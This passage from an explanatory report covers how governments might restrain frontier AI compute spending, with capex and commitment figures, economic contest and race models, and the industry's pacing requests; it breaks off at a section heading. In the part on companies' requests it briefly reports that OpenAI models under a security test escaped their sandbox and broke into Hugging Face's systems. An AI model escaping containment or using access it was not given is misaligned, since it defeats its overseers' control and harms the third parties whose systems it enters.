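# Government restraint of frontier AI spending: mechanisms, precedents and political economy

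## What would a government be restraining?

Government restraint of frontier AI spending is the use of public power to slow or stop investment in the most capable AI models. "Frontier AI" means those models and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies and their suppliers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing power. By late 2026 several of their leaders were asking governments for binding limits on the pace of development. A government that wanted to impose such limits would first have to decide what to limit, because companies use the same chips for several purposes and the money passes through several sets of accounts.

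### Compute and its uses

Compute, the field's word for computing power, covers the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. The chips are the most important physical input to AI, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry. One company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of these chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

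Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model for paying customers, free users or the company's own engineers. Before committing to a big training run, researchers also run experiments in which they train trial models at various scales, test new methods, generate artificial training data and build models that the company never releases. Safety researchers need chips too, to test models for dangerous behaviour and to try out ways of preventing it.

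A developer can train models, serve customers and do safety research on the same hardware. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 ahead of its stock-market listing, Anthropic called its compute "a single, fungible pool". *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes the phrase in an economic model of how a developer divides its chips. An hour of chip time used for safety research can't be used to serve customers or advance the next model. The pool is not fully flexible, however. Gan notes that Anthropic also warned investors it could end up holding infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

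Anthropic's accounts show unusually clearly how an AI developer divides its compute spending. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which only $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Free access accounted for at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic has put safety work at about 6% of its research compute, but this estimate is weak because it rests on best-effort labels for a single week.

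The final training run that yields a named model accounts for a small part of research compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared spending on final runs with total research compute spending at three companies. They took the research budgets of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from listing documents. They then converted estimates of each model's FLOP into dollars, using chip speeds, utilisation rates and hourly rental prices, and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The sample is small and the error bars are wide. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

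Compute is an AI company's largest cost. Epoch AI, working from press reports, puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for inference, which together make up 70%. The equivalent share was 62% at Z.ai and 57% at MiniMax. Compute costs this much because each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and companies use so many. The power capacity that OpenAI has disclosed corresponds, by Epoch AI's conversion, to about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard unit. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on accounts made public through the press.

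### Money spent and money promised

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centres and power supply. The totals people usually quote cover Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, by a Financial Times count. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent over $515 billion, including over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026).

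The $720–740 billion figure for all of 2026 is guidance, meaning what the companies tell investors they intend to spend, and it can change. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion in October because suppliers delivered capacity late. The quarterly figures by company below come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times and gives a slightly lower total of $207 billion. The guidance is from Fitzgerald.

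| Company | Spent, third quarter of 2026 | Planned, whole of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | over $50 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | $135–145 billion |

In their latest earnings reports, Alphabet and Meta indicated the direction of their 2027 spending but gave no totals. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that capex would rise significantly, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Meta told investors that it planned to bet even more aggressively on AI, according to Love and Soper's *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (2026). The trillion-dollar figures in circulation come from analysts. Bank of America estimates up to $1,163 billion for the largest data-centre operators, according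 to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, did give a figure of $278 billion for 2027, after $88.1 billion in 2026.

None of these totals measures frontier AI alone. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of the money goes on leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

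OpenAI and Anthropic have largely rented their compute. They record their payments as operating expenses, while Amazon, Google or Microsoft records many of the same chips as capex, so adding the two sets of figures counts those chips twice. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, as Josh You calculated in a November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

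Anthropic's spending commitments are far larger than its payments. In an amendment to its prospectus on 10 November 2026, it reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Earlier press totals range from $518 billion to $807 billion, partly because some counts mix fixed commitments with possible spending, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains. A firmer minimum is the amount Anthropic owes three cloud suppliers even if it doesn't use the capacity, which is at least $276.2 billion, with $121.3 billion due to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft.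 Anthropic pays this only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. OpenAI has filed its prospectus only confidentially, so outsiders cannot see a comparable schedule.

### Four meanings of a halt

A demand to "halt compute spending" can mean any of these:

1. Less total capex: fewer chips and data centres, whatever their purpose.
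2. Smaller training runs: a ceiling on the FLOP that go into any one model.
3. Less compute for capability research: fewer chips, across all experiments and training runs, for making models more capable.
4. Later release: the company builds the model on schedule and waits before it sells access.

Suppose a law had halved the size of every final training run in 2024. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, including, by Epoch's estimate, about $500 million on final runs. The law would have freed $250 million, or 5% of that $5 billion. OpenAI could have spent it all on experiments, leaving its total spending and the number of chips used for capability research unchanged. It could also have released the resulting models whenever it liked.

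Even without any law, training compute and total spending have already moved in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier, though Epoch AI did not expect the next generation to repeat the pattern. Meanwhile, OpenAI's total compute spending rose from about $7 billion in 2024 to about $17 billion in 2025. The 2024 figure adds research compute of $5 billion to the $1.8 billion for inference that Epoch AI reports, and the 2025 figure is a third of the 2026 budget.

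A limit on total capex could also fail to restrain frontier training if most AI compute serves other purposes, because frontier developers could outbid the other users for the smaller supply and train as before. Any effect would be delayed. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it would keep receiving deliveries for a year or more after a freeze on new orders.

It is harder to estimate how much a cut in research compute would slow progress. Gan's model assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to (*xK*)^ε, where *K* is the developer's total compute, *x* is the share used for capability research, and ε measures how strongly progress responds to compute. If ε is one half, halving the research share cuts the pace to 1/√2, or 71%, of what it was. Gan applies this to a scenario in which a developer needs 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that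 outperforms the top human experts. If total compute stayed constant, halving the research share would add 7.5 months. If total compute doubled every six months, it would add only 4.1 months, because the developer would have more chips by the later stages. A limit on research compute therefore delays progress much less when capex keeps growing. The size of these delays depends on the assumed scenario and value of ε.

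In the same model, a safety quota slows frontier development only if the developer takes the chips from capability research. If a government made the developer raise its safety share from 5% of compute to nearly 15%, and the developer took the extra chips from serving customers, every new capability would still arrive on its original date.

Later release is the mildest of the four, and companies already practise it. Anthropic told investors that it has delayed releases, and limited who gets a model first, so that safety measures could keep pace. Such a delay protects the public from misuse of the model, but it doesn't restrict use inside the company, where a model can start speeding up research months before any customer sees it. Internal use matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. The blogger thezvi,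 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads that process as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

### Two reasons for restraint

One reason to want restraint is the fear that AI will advance faster than anyone can make it safe, and that people will misuse it or lose control of it. Gan divides the danger into a risk that accrues each month that a model of a given capability is in use, and a risk that comes with each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Slower progress prolongs exposure to the monthly risk and leaves the risk per step unchanged. It helps by giving safety researchers more time to reduce both. If they learned nothing in the extra time, shifting compute out of capability research would raise the total danger in Gan's model. Someone who wants restraint for this reason should therefore care whether safety research advances during a slowdown.

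The other reason is money. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had free cash flow, the cash left after capex, of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025; a year later it was negative $45.2 billion. With Microsoft and the software company Oracle, they issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) singles out the mismatch between Anthropic's fixed bills and its customers' freedom to leave at any time. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* (2026) compares the spending to the telecoms boom of the 1990s, after which only 5% of installed fibre capacity was in use in 2001. The cables did fill up a decade later, after several dozen bankruptcies. However, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) takes Anthropic as its test case and concludes that finance is unlikely to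 be the immediate obstacle to further growth. Whether the spending is excessive is a separate question, and "overinvestment" can mean investing more than the companies would choose jointly or more than benefits society.

The two motives call for different rules. A developer that pays for its training runs out of profits is no danger to lenders, but it would still worry anyone who fears loss of control. A half-empty data centre built with borrowed money to run chatbots is a problem for bondholders but does not bring dangerous AI closer. Limits on borrowing would therefore address only the second case, and limits on research compute only the first.

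The rules can also conflict. Anthropic owes that $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, so a law that idled its chips or held back its products would cut its revenue without reducing what it owes. That would work against a regulator trying to prevent defaults.

Governments can restrain frontier AI with three kinds of measures. Rules on models require a company to obtain a licence, pass a test or wait out a pause before it trains or releases a model. Limits on compute restrict the chips a company may buy or the computation it may perform, whether in one training run, for one purpose or in total. Limits on sites, power and finance slow the construction of data centres through building permits, grid connections and credit, regardless of what the data centres will run.

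## Why might AI companies spend more than they want to?

An AI company can believe that its industry spends too much and still have good reason to spend more, because a rival that keeps spending may take its customers. If every company is in that position, a limit that binds them all could leave them all richer. This is the commercial case for the limits their leaders have requested, but it holds only if much of the money goes toward taking business from one another rather than making the market bigger.

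### A contest for a fixed prize

In economics a contest is a competition in which everyone pays to improve their chance of a prize and the losers don't get their money back. Lawsuits, lobbying and bids to host the Olympic Games are all examples, according to Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field from 2007. In the simplest version, *n* equal firms compete for a prize worth *V*, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of everything the firms spend. If a firm spends *g* and its rivals together spend *R*, its expected profit is

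*V* × *g*/(*g* + *R*) − *g*.

The firm goes on spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *VR*/(*g* + *R*)² = 1. Equal firms all spend the same amount, so *R* = (*n* − 1)*g*, and the solution is

*g* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*².

At that level, no firm can gain by changing its own spending while the others keep theirs the same. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

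Suppose three AI companies compete for a prize worth $900 billion, and each company's chance of winning depends only on how much it spends relative to the others. If each spends $200 billion, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth $300 billion, so it expects to net $100 billion. If a law caps spending at $100 billion each, their chances stay the same and each expects to net $200 billion.

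| All figures in $ billion | One company spends | Each rival spends | The company nets | Each rival nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Common cap of 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| One company alone holds to 100 | 100 | 217 | 68 | 149 |
| One company secretly breaks the cap | 224 | 100 | 251 | 112 |

If only one company limits its spending to $100 billion, it ends up worse off than if it had set no limit, because its chance of winning falls from 33% to 19%. Its rivals spend slightly more than before, since each dollar they spend is now a larger share of the total, and the industry's total spending falls only from $600 billion to $534 billion.

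The bottom row of the table shows why a promise to keep to the cap would not be enough. When all three companies are spending at the cap, one more dollar of spending would raise any company's expected winnings by two dollars. Each company would therefore break the rule if it could do so without being caught, even though it wants the rule to exist.

These results depend on how strongly spending affects the outcome. Corchón's formula represents this sensitivity with a parameter, ε, and equilibrium spending is proportional to it. The example sets ε to one, but nobody knows its value for frontier AI. If it were one half, each company would spend only $100 billion without any law, and the cap would change nothing. If it were 1.5, each would spend $300 billion, and their combined spending would equal the value of the prize. The legal scholar Richard Posner thought such competitions normally end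 this way, a view that *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* calls Posner's postulate.

The prize may also grow with the spending, because AI companies build products that people did not previously have, whereas bidding for the Olympics does not create more Games to host. Corchón allows for this by letting each dollar spent add *a* dollars to the prize. If *a* is one half, each company in the example spends $400 billion and still nets $100 billion, and a law that halved their spending would again double their profit. A cap can therefore raise profits even if spending enlarges the market somewhat. It would cost the companies money once an extra dollar of spending added more than a dollar to what they can earn between them. Corchón excludes that case, since firms would have a reason to spend without limit.

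### Patent races, extra entrants and hockey helmets

Economists studied wasteful competition in research long before frontier AI. In a patent race, several firms pay for research and the first to succeed takes the whole reward. The classic models are in *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) and *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980). They relate the speed of research to the number of competitors. In their review of earlier work in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) explain that each firm in these models makes a single investment choice.

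Suppose two firms are racing to patent the same invention, and one could finish six weeks before the other by spending more. The public would get the invention only six weeks sooner, but the firm would get a patent that otherwise belonged to its rival, so it would spend up to the patent's full value to finish first. Loury showed that a given number of firms will invest more than is best for society, because each ignores that its rivals are doing the same work. This fits frontier AI imperfectly, because a company that reaches some level of capability a few months late can usually still sell its model, so the leader wins an advantage but not the whole market.

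Competition can also draw too many companies into a market. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) examines markets in which each new firm has to pay a fixed cost before it can sell anything. Suppose an entrant pays $5 billion to develop a model and then earns $10 billion, of which $8 billion comes from customers who leave its rivals. The entrant makes a profit of $5 billion, but the industry as a whole has spent $5 billion to gain $2 billion. Mankiw and Whinston called this effect business stealing. They also found that too few firms may enter when products differ, because an entrant can't capture in its price all the extra value that a different product gives customers. Frontier developers pay separately for similar experiments and training runs, which suggests duplication, but their models are not identical.

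The best-known example of a rule that people want but will not follow alone comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with Teddy Green, a Boston Bruins player who suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. Players still would not choose to wear helmets. Some were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, according to a *Newsweek* report that Schelling quoted. Yet when hockey players vote in secret, they almost always favour making helmets compulsory, according to an article on Schelling's work (Taipei Times, 2005). A player without a helmet may have a slight edge over opponents who wear one, but if nobody wears one, the edge disappears and everyone is still in danger.

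The comparison between hockey players and AI companies has two weak points. First, players voting on helmets by secret ballot have no reason to pretend, whereas an AI executive who publicly asks for regulation may be seeking goodwill or expecting a refusal. Second, people other than the players lose little when players wear helmets, but if AI companies spend less, their customers may wait longer for better products, and chipmakers and builders will lose orders.

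### Does AI spending fit the theory?

Some executives have talked about AI spending as if it were a contest, in which falling behind is a greater risk than building data centres that sit idle. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the company's July 2024 earnings call that the risk of investing too little was far greater than the risk of investing too much. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg conceded in a podcast interview in September 2025 that his company might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but said that being too slow was the higher risk.

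These remarks don't prove that the companies would jointly prefer to spend less, because an executive who expected a huge market for AI would say the same. Pichai also argued that Alphabet could put surplus infrastructure to other uses. A company that can reuse its data centres risks less than it would in the pure contest assumed in the theory, where the loser recovers nothing.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken more about the opposite danger of buying too much. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he explained why he did not buy as much compute as his own forecasts might justify. A company has to order capacity well before it knows its future revenue, and if it buys for fast growth that arrives even a year late, it could go bankrupt. The simple contest leaves out this limit on competitive spending. The limit does not seem tight, since by November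 Anthropic had reported the $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations described in the previous section.

The main evidence against joint overinvestment is strong demand. When Amodei gave that interview, Anthropic had just reported annualised revenue of $14 billion, after growing more than tenfold in each of three years. Suppliers have also been short of capacity. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that it expected shortages until at least the middle of 2026. When it lowered its spending plan a year later, it gave late delivery as the reason. If companies were only taking customers from one another, there should be more idle capacity.

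Shortages are weaker evidence of customer demand than they seem, because AI companies use much of the capacity themselves. Only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. Using chips to serve paying customers adds to the industry's sales, at least if those customers would not have bought from a competitor, while using them to release a better model two months before rivals may mostly shift customers from one company to another. The contest model therefore probably fits research spending better than spending on serving customers.

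Research that looks wasteful to the companies may still benefit society. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) used two decades of data on American firms to separate how much a firm's research helps others working on similar technology from how much it takes sales from firms with similar products. This was possible because firms that work on similar technology often don't sell competing products. The paper found both effects, but the help was larger. It put the return to society at about 55%, against 21% for the firm that paid for the research. On those figures, companies do too little research.

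That result is an average over many industries, uses data that end long before the current AI boom, and does not account for the risk of catastrophe. It still seriously weakens the case for restraining AI research on grounds of waste alone. The evidence makes it plausible that rivalry pushes up research spending, but it does not establish that the companies as a group, let alone society, would gain from spending less.

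### Racing when everyone shares the danger

The case for a common rule changes if faster research makes a catastrophe more likely. Each company can then profit from spending at a pace that is too fast for the companies as a group. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to work out how much too fast that pace is, by extending the previous section's model of a single developer to several competing companies.

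The period is the same, from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms the top human experts. Each company chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research and keeps to that share throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. If any company's AI causes a catastrophe, all the companies lose everything. Otherwise, each keeps an ordinary business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as that business.

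A company that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a given rival by *e*^κ, where κ measures how decisive a head start is. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A company one year ahead of two level rivals would have a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level.

We can find the speed each company chooses by looking at the effect of one more month of delay. In Gan's main case, the extra month makes a catastrophe less likely because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives. Gan defines the value of a month as the resulting fall in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period.

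Under a common rule, all the companies wait together, so none falls behind. The only cost of waiting a month is that profits arrive a month later, which Gan puts at 0.25%, or 3% a year. The companies would therefore want the rule to keep slowing them down until the value of waiting another month had fallen to 0.25%.

A company acting alone does a different sum. Its delay makes only its own AI safer, and in a three-company industry that is one third of the danger. It still pays the full cost of waiting, and it also loses ground in the contest. With *N* companies, a discount rate of *r* per month, and a prize that makes up a fraction π of the industry's total value, a company accepts another month of delay only if

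value of a month ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

For three companies and a π of one half, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times what the industry would require if it decided together. Only 0.5 percentage points of the gap come from what Gan calls the hazard externality, where a company ignores the protection its delay gives to others. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

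| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but a head start wins nothing | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
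| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 5.8%, but it nearly bans capability research and involves a delay of more than four years. The version that limits the delay to 12 months better reflects what a government might achieve, and it leaves the risk at 47%.

Restraint by one company would reduce the risk much less than a common rule. If a single company cut its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement from a common rule. If the company cut its share only to 10%, its rivals would cut theirs to 46%, and the probability would fall to 68%.

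The rivals slow down here, whereas in the $900 billion example they spent more. Gan finds that after a small cut by one company, its rivals slow down if the prize is large relative to the companies' ordinary business and speed up if it is small. The main case lies exactly on the boundary between the two, so a small cut would at first have no effect on rivals. The model is therefore not a reliable guide to how competitors would react to a pledge.

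In this model, rules about safety work don't replace rules about speed. If every company had to put 25% of its compute into safety, the racing companies would raise their research share to the remaining 75%, leaving none for customers. The risk would fall to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if there were also a common rule on research. For that reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but lets each company set its own speed.

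Gan also describes a way to slow the race without limiting anyone's research. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's research would speed up its competitors' AI as well as its own. The companies would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, companies publish late and omit a good deal, and what they publish also reaches foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

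For a government interested in spending, Gan's most important assumption is that the total supply of compute doubles every six months whatever the companies decide. Over 69 months, that would multiply it about 2,900 times. Gan's common rule therefore limits what companies may do with the chips, not their capital expenditure. The result does not directly support a cap on data centres, and it depends on the companies financing vast growth in compute while they hold back the research that is expected to make them rich.

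### How much weight can Gan's figures bear?

The most striking numbers in the racing case are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes the targets as judgements. Gan also assumed the 50% research share, then chose the value of κ that makes three racing companies settle on exactly that share. The model therefore shows only that if companies did race this fast under so much danger, impatience and a disregard for others' safety would not be enough to explain it. It cannot show that companies do race this fast, or that the contest is as strong as it appears.

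Gan's estimate of the contest's effect also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If each company is first made to count all the danger it creates, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65%.

The common rule provides less benefit if the estimated danger is lower. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race, the rule reduces that chance to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest then accounts for an average of 44% of the gap.

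The model can't be calibrated to a full-speed probability below about 11.8%. The danger is then too small to hold companies back, and they would devote more than half of their compute to research even if a head start won them nothing. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, which, taken at face value, fall below that limit. Gan replies that the model assumes a full-speed race, and that the probability given such a race should be higher than a general estimate.

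The calibration also fails if the period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then concentrated in fewer months, and a company can reduce its exposure by getting through them quickly. With a nine-month period, no value of κ makes 50% the best choice for a company whose rivals put 50% into research. It would do better either to slow almost to a halt or to race at the maximum. The calibration also fails if a 12-month pause at the start would still leave the risk above about 49% (Gan assumes 40%), or if more than about 79% of the danger came from having AI in use rather than from each new step in capability.

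When Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and varies the length of the period from nine to 36 months, the racing companies always go faster than the common rule would allow. Their risk is between 66% and 79%, against roughly 4 to 10% under the rule. The direction of the result is therefore more robust than its size, but, as in the single-developer model, it depends on safety researchers making good use of the extra time. If the researchers learned nothing, even companies that decided together would choose not to slow down.

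### What other race models add

Concern about this kind of race is older than today's AI companies. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between zero and one. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

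If no team knows how skilled anyone is, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. Here *n* is the number of teams, μ is the range of possible skill, and *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If μ and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams minded losing only half as much, the risk would be zero. A common rule would remove the option to skimp on safety, a merger would reduce the number of teams, and an agreement to share the benefits would reduce enmity.

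*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that fewer competitors mean less danger. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human abilities or better across most mental work. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

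In the same paper, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but more dangerous when there are many. A government cap on compute could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry, which frontier AI arguably is. Nobody has shown whether today's handful of companies is small enough for this to apply.

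Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about one company's restraint. In their model, a firm that could credibly commit to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down as well, and all of them might gain. Rivals thus respond to one company's caution by spending more in the simple contest, slowing down only partway in Gan's main case, and slowing down too in this model. An argument for legislation that relies on any one of these reactions is weak. But in all three kinds of model, a common rule could improve on what companies would choose alone.

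Fudenberg and Koh ask when such a rule would be needed. In their model, two companies can speed up or slow down AI development at any time, while safety improves at a steady rate that neither controls. There is no danger unless the more advanced company's AI exceeds the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

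Everything then depends on how dangerous it is to race. Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which its rival's capability reduces that profit, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum speed of development. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

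- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both companies earn more by racing than by pacing, even jointly. They race.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both would prefer to pace together, but neither gains by slowing down if the other will race regardless. Either outcome can persist.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, the danger is so great that racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. A company would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never did.

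In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. If a company with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing, the company earns 0.3396 times a fixed amount based on its starting profit. It would have earned 0.3448 times that amount if it had raced from the start. This small difference is enough to keep both companies racing, even though they would prefer not to.

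In that middle range, a common rule does relieve companies of competitive pressure. Below it, a binding limit would cost the companies money, and a government would have to justify the limit by harm to other people, which Fudenberg and Koh leave out of the companies' calculations. Above it, companies that understood the danger would have their own reasons to slow down. Even in the middle range, a law might not be necessary, because each company could keep to a slower pace as long as the other did and threaten to race if the other sped up.

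That threat works only if companies can see what their competitors are doing. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay between when a company develops a model internally and when its rival finds out. During that time, the company can race undetected and build a lead the rival may never close. With a moderate hazard, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, so an outside evaluator with access to internal models would help.

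Armstrong and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, teams that know one another's abilities take more risks than teams that know nothing, because a close competitor gives the leader a reason to cut corners. But these teams choose once and can't respond to what they learn. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating too. If it would find out too late, the rival does better to race in secret than to keep the bargain, even though both would be better off if both kept it.

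## What have the AI companies asked for, and why can they not agree among themselves?

AI companies have asked the US government for help with restraint since 2023. They first asked for a licensing agency and have since asked for a legal power to stop a training run, but none of their main requests has included a limit on capital expenditure.

### From licences to a speed limit

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain capability level and revoke licences where necessary. Days later he and two colleagues published a post comparing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to nuclear power. They wanted strong public oversight of it but opposed licences and audits for less capable systems, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’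 is Like Nuclear Power*. They also raised the idea of limiting how much frontier capability could grow each year. Congress did not create the licensing agency Altman had proposed.

In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, head of the company's research institute, argued in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop together, be able to check on one another, and agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. OpenAI had published a different view the day before, saying that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, rather than private companies acting alone, according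 to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*.

In July, OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that later that month, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy specialist who had spoken to many signatories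 as saying that they did not want a pause.

Amodei asked for more on 12 September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access to its work, similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
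3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought that even one or two extra years spent on making AI behave as people intend could greatly reduce the risk. The limits in the second step could cover training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight. Companies that agree to such limits may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

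On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

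### The two statements of 30 November

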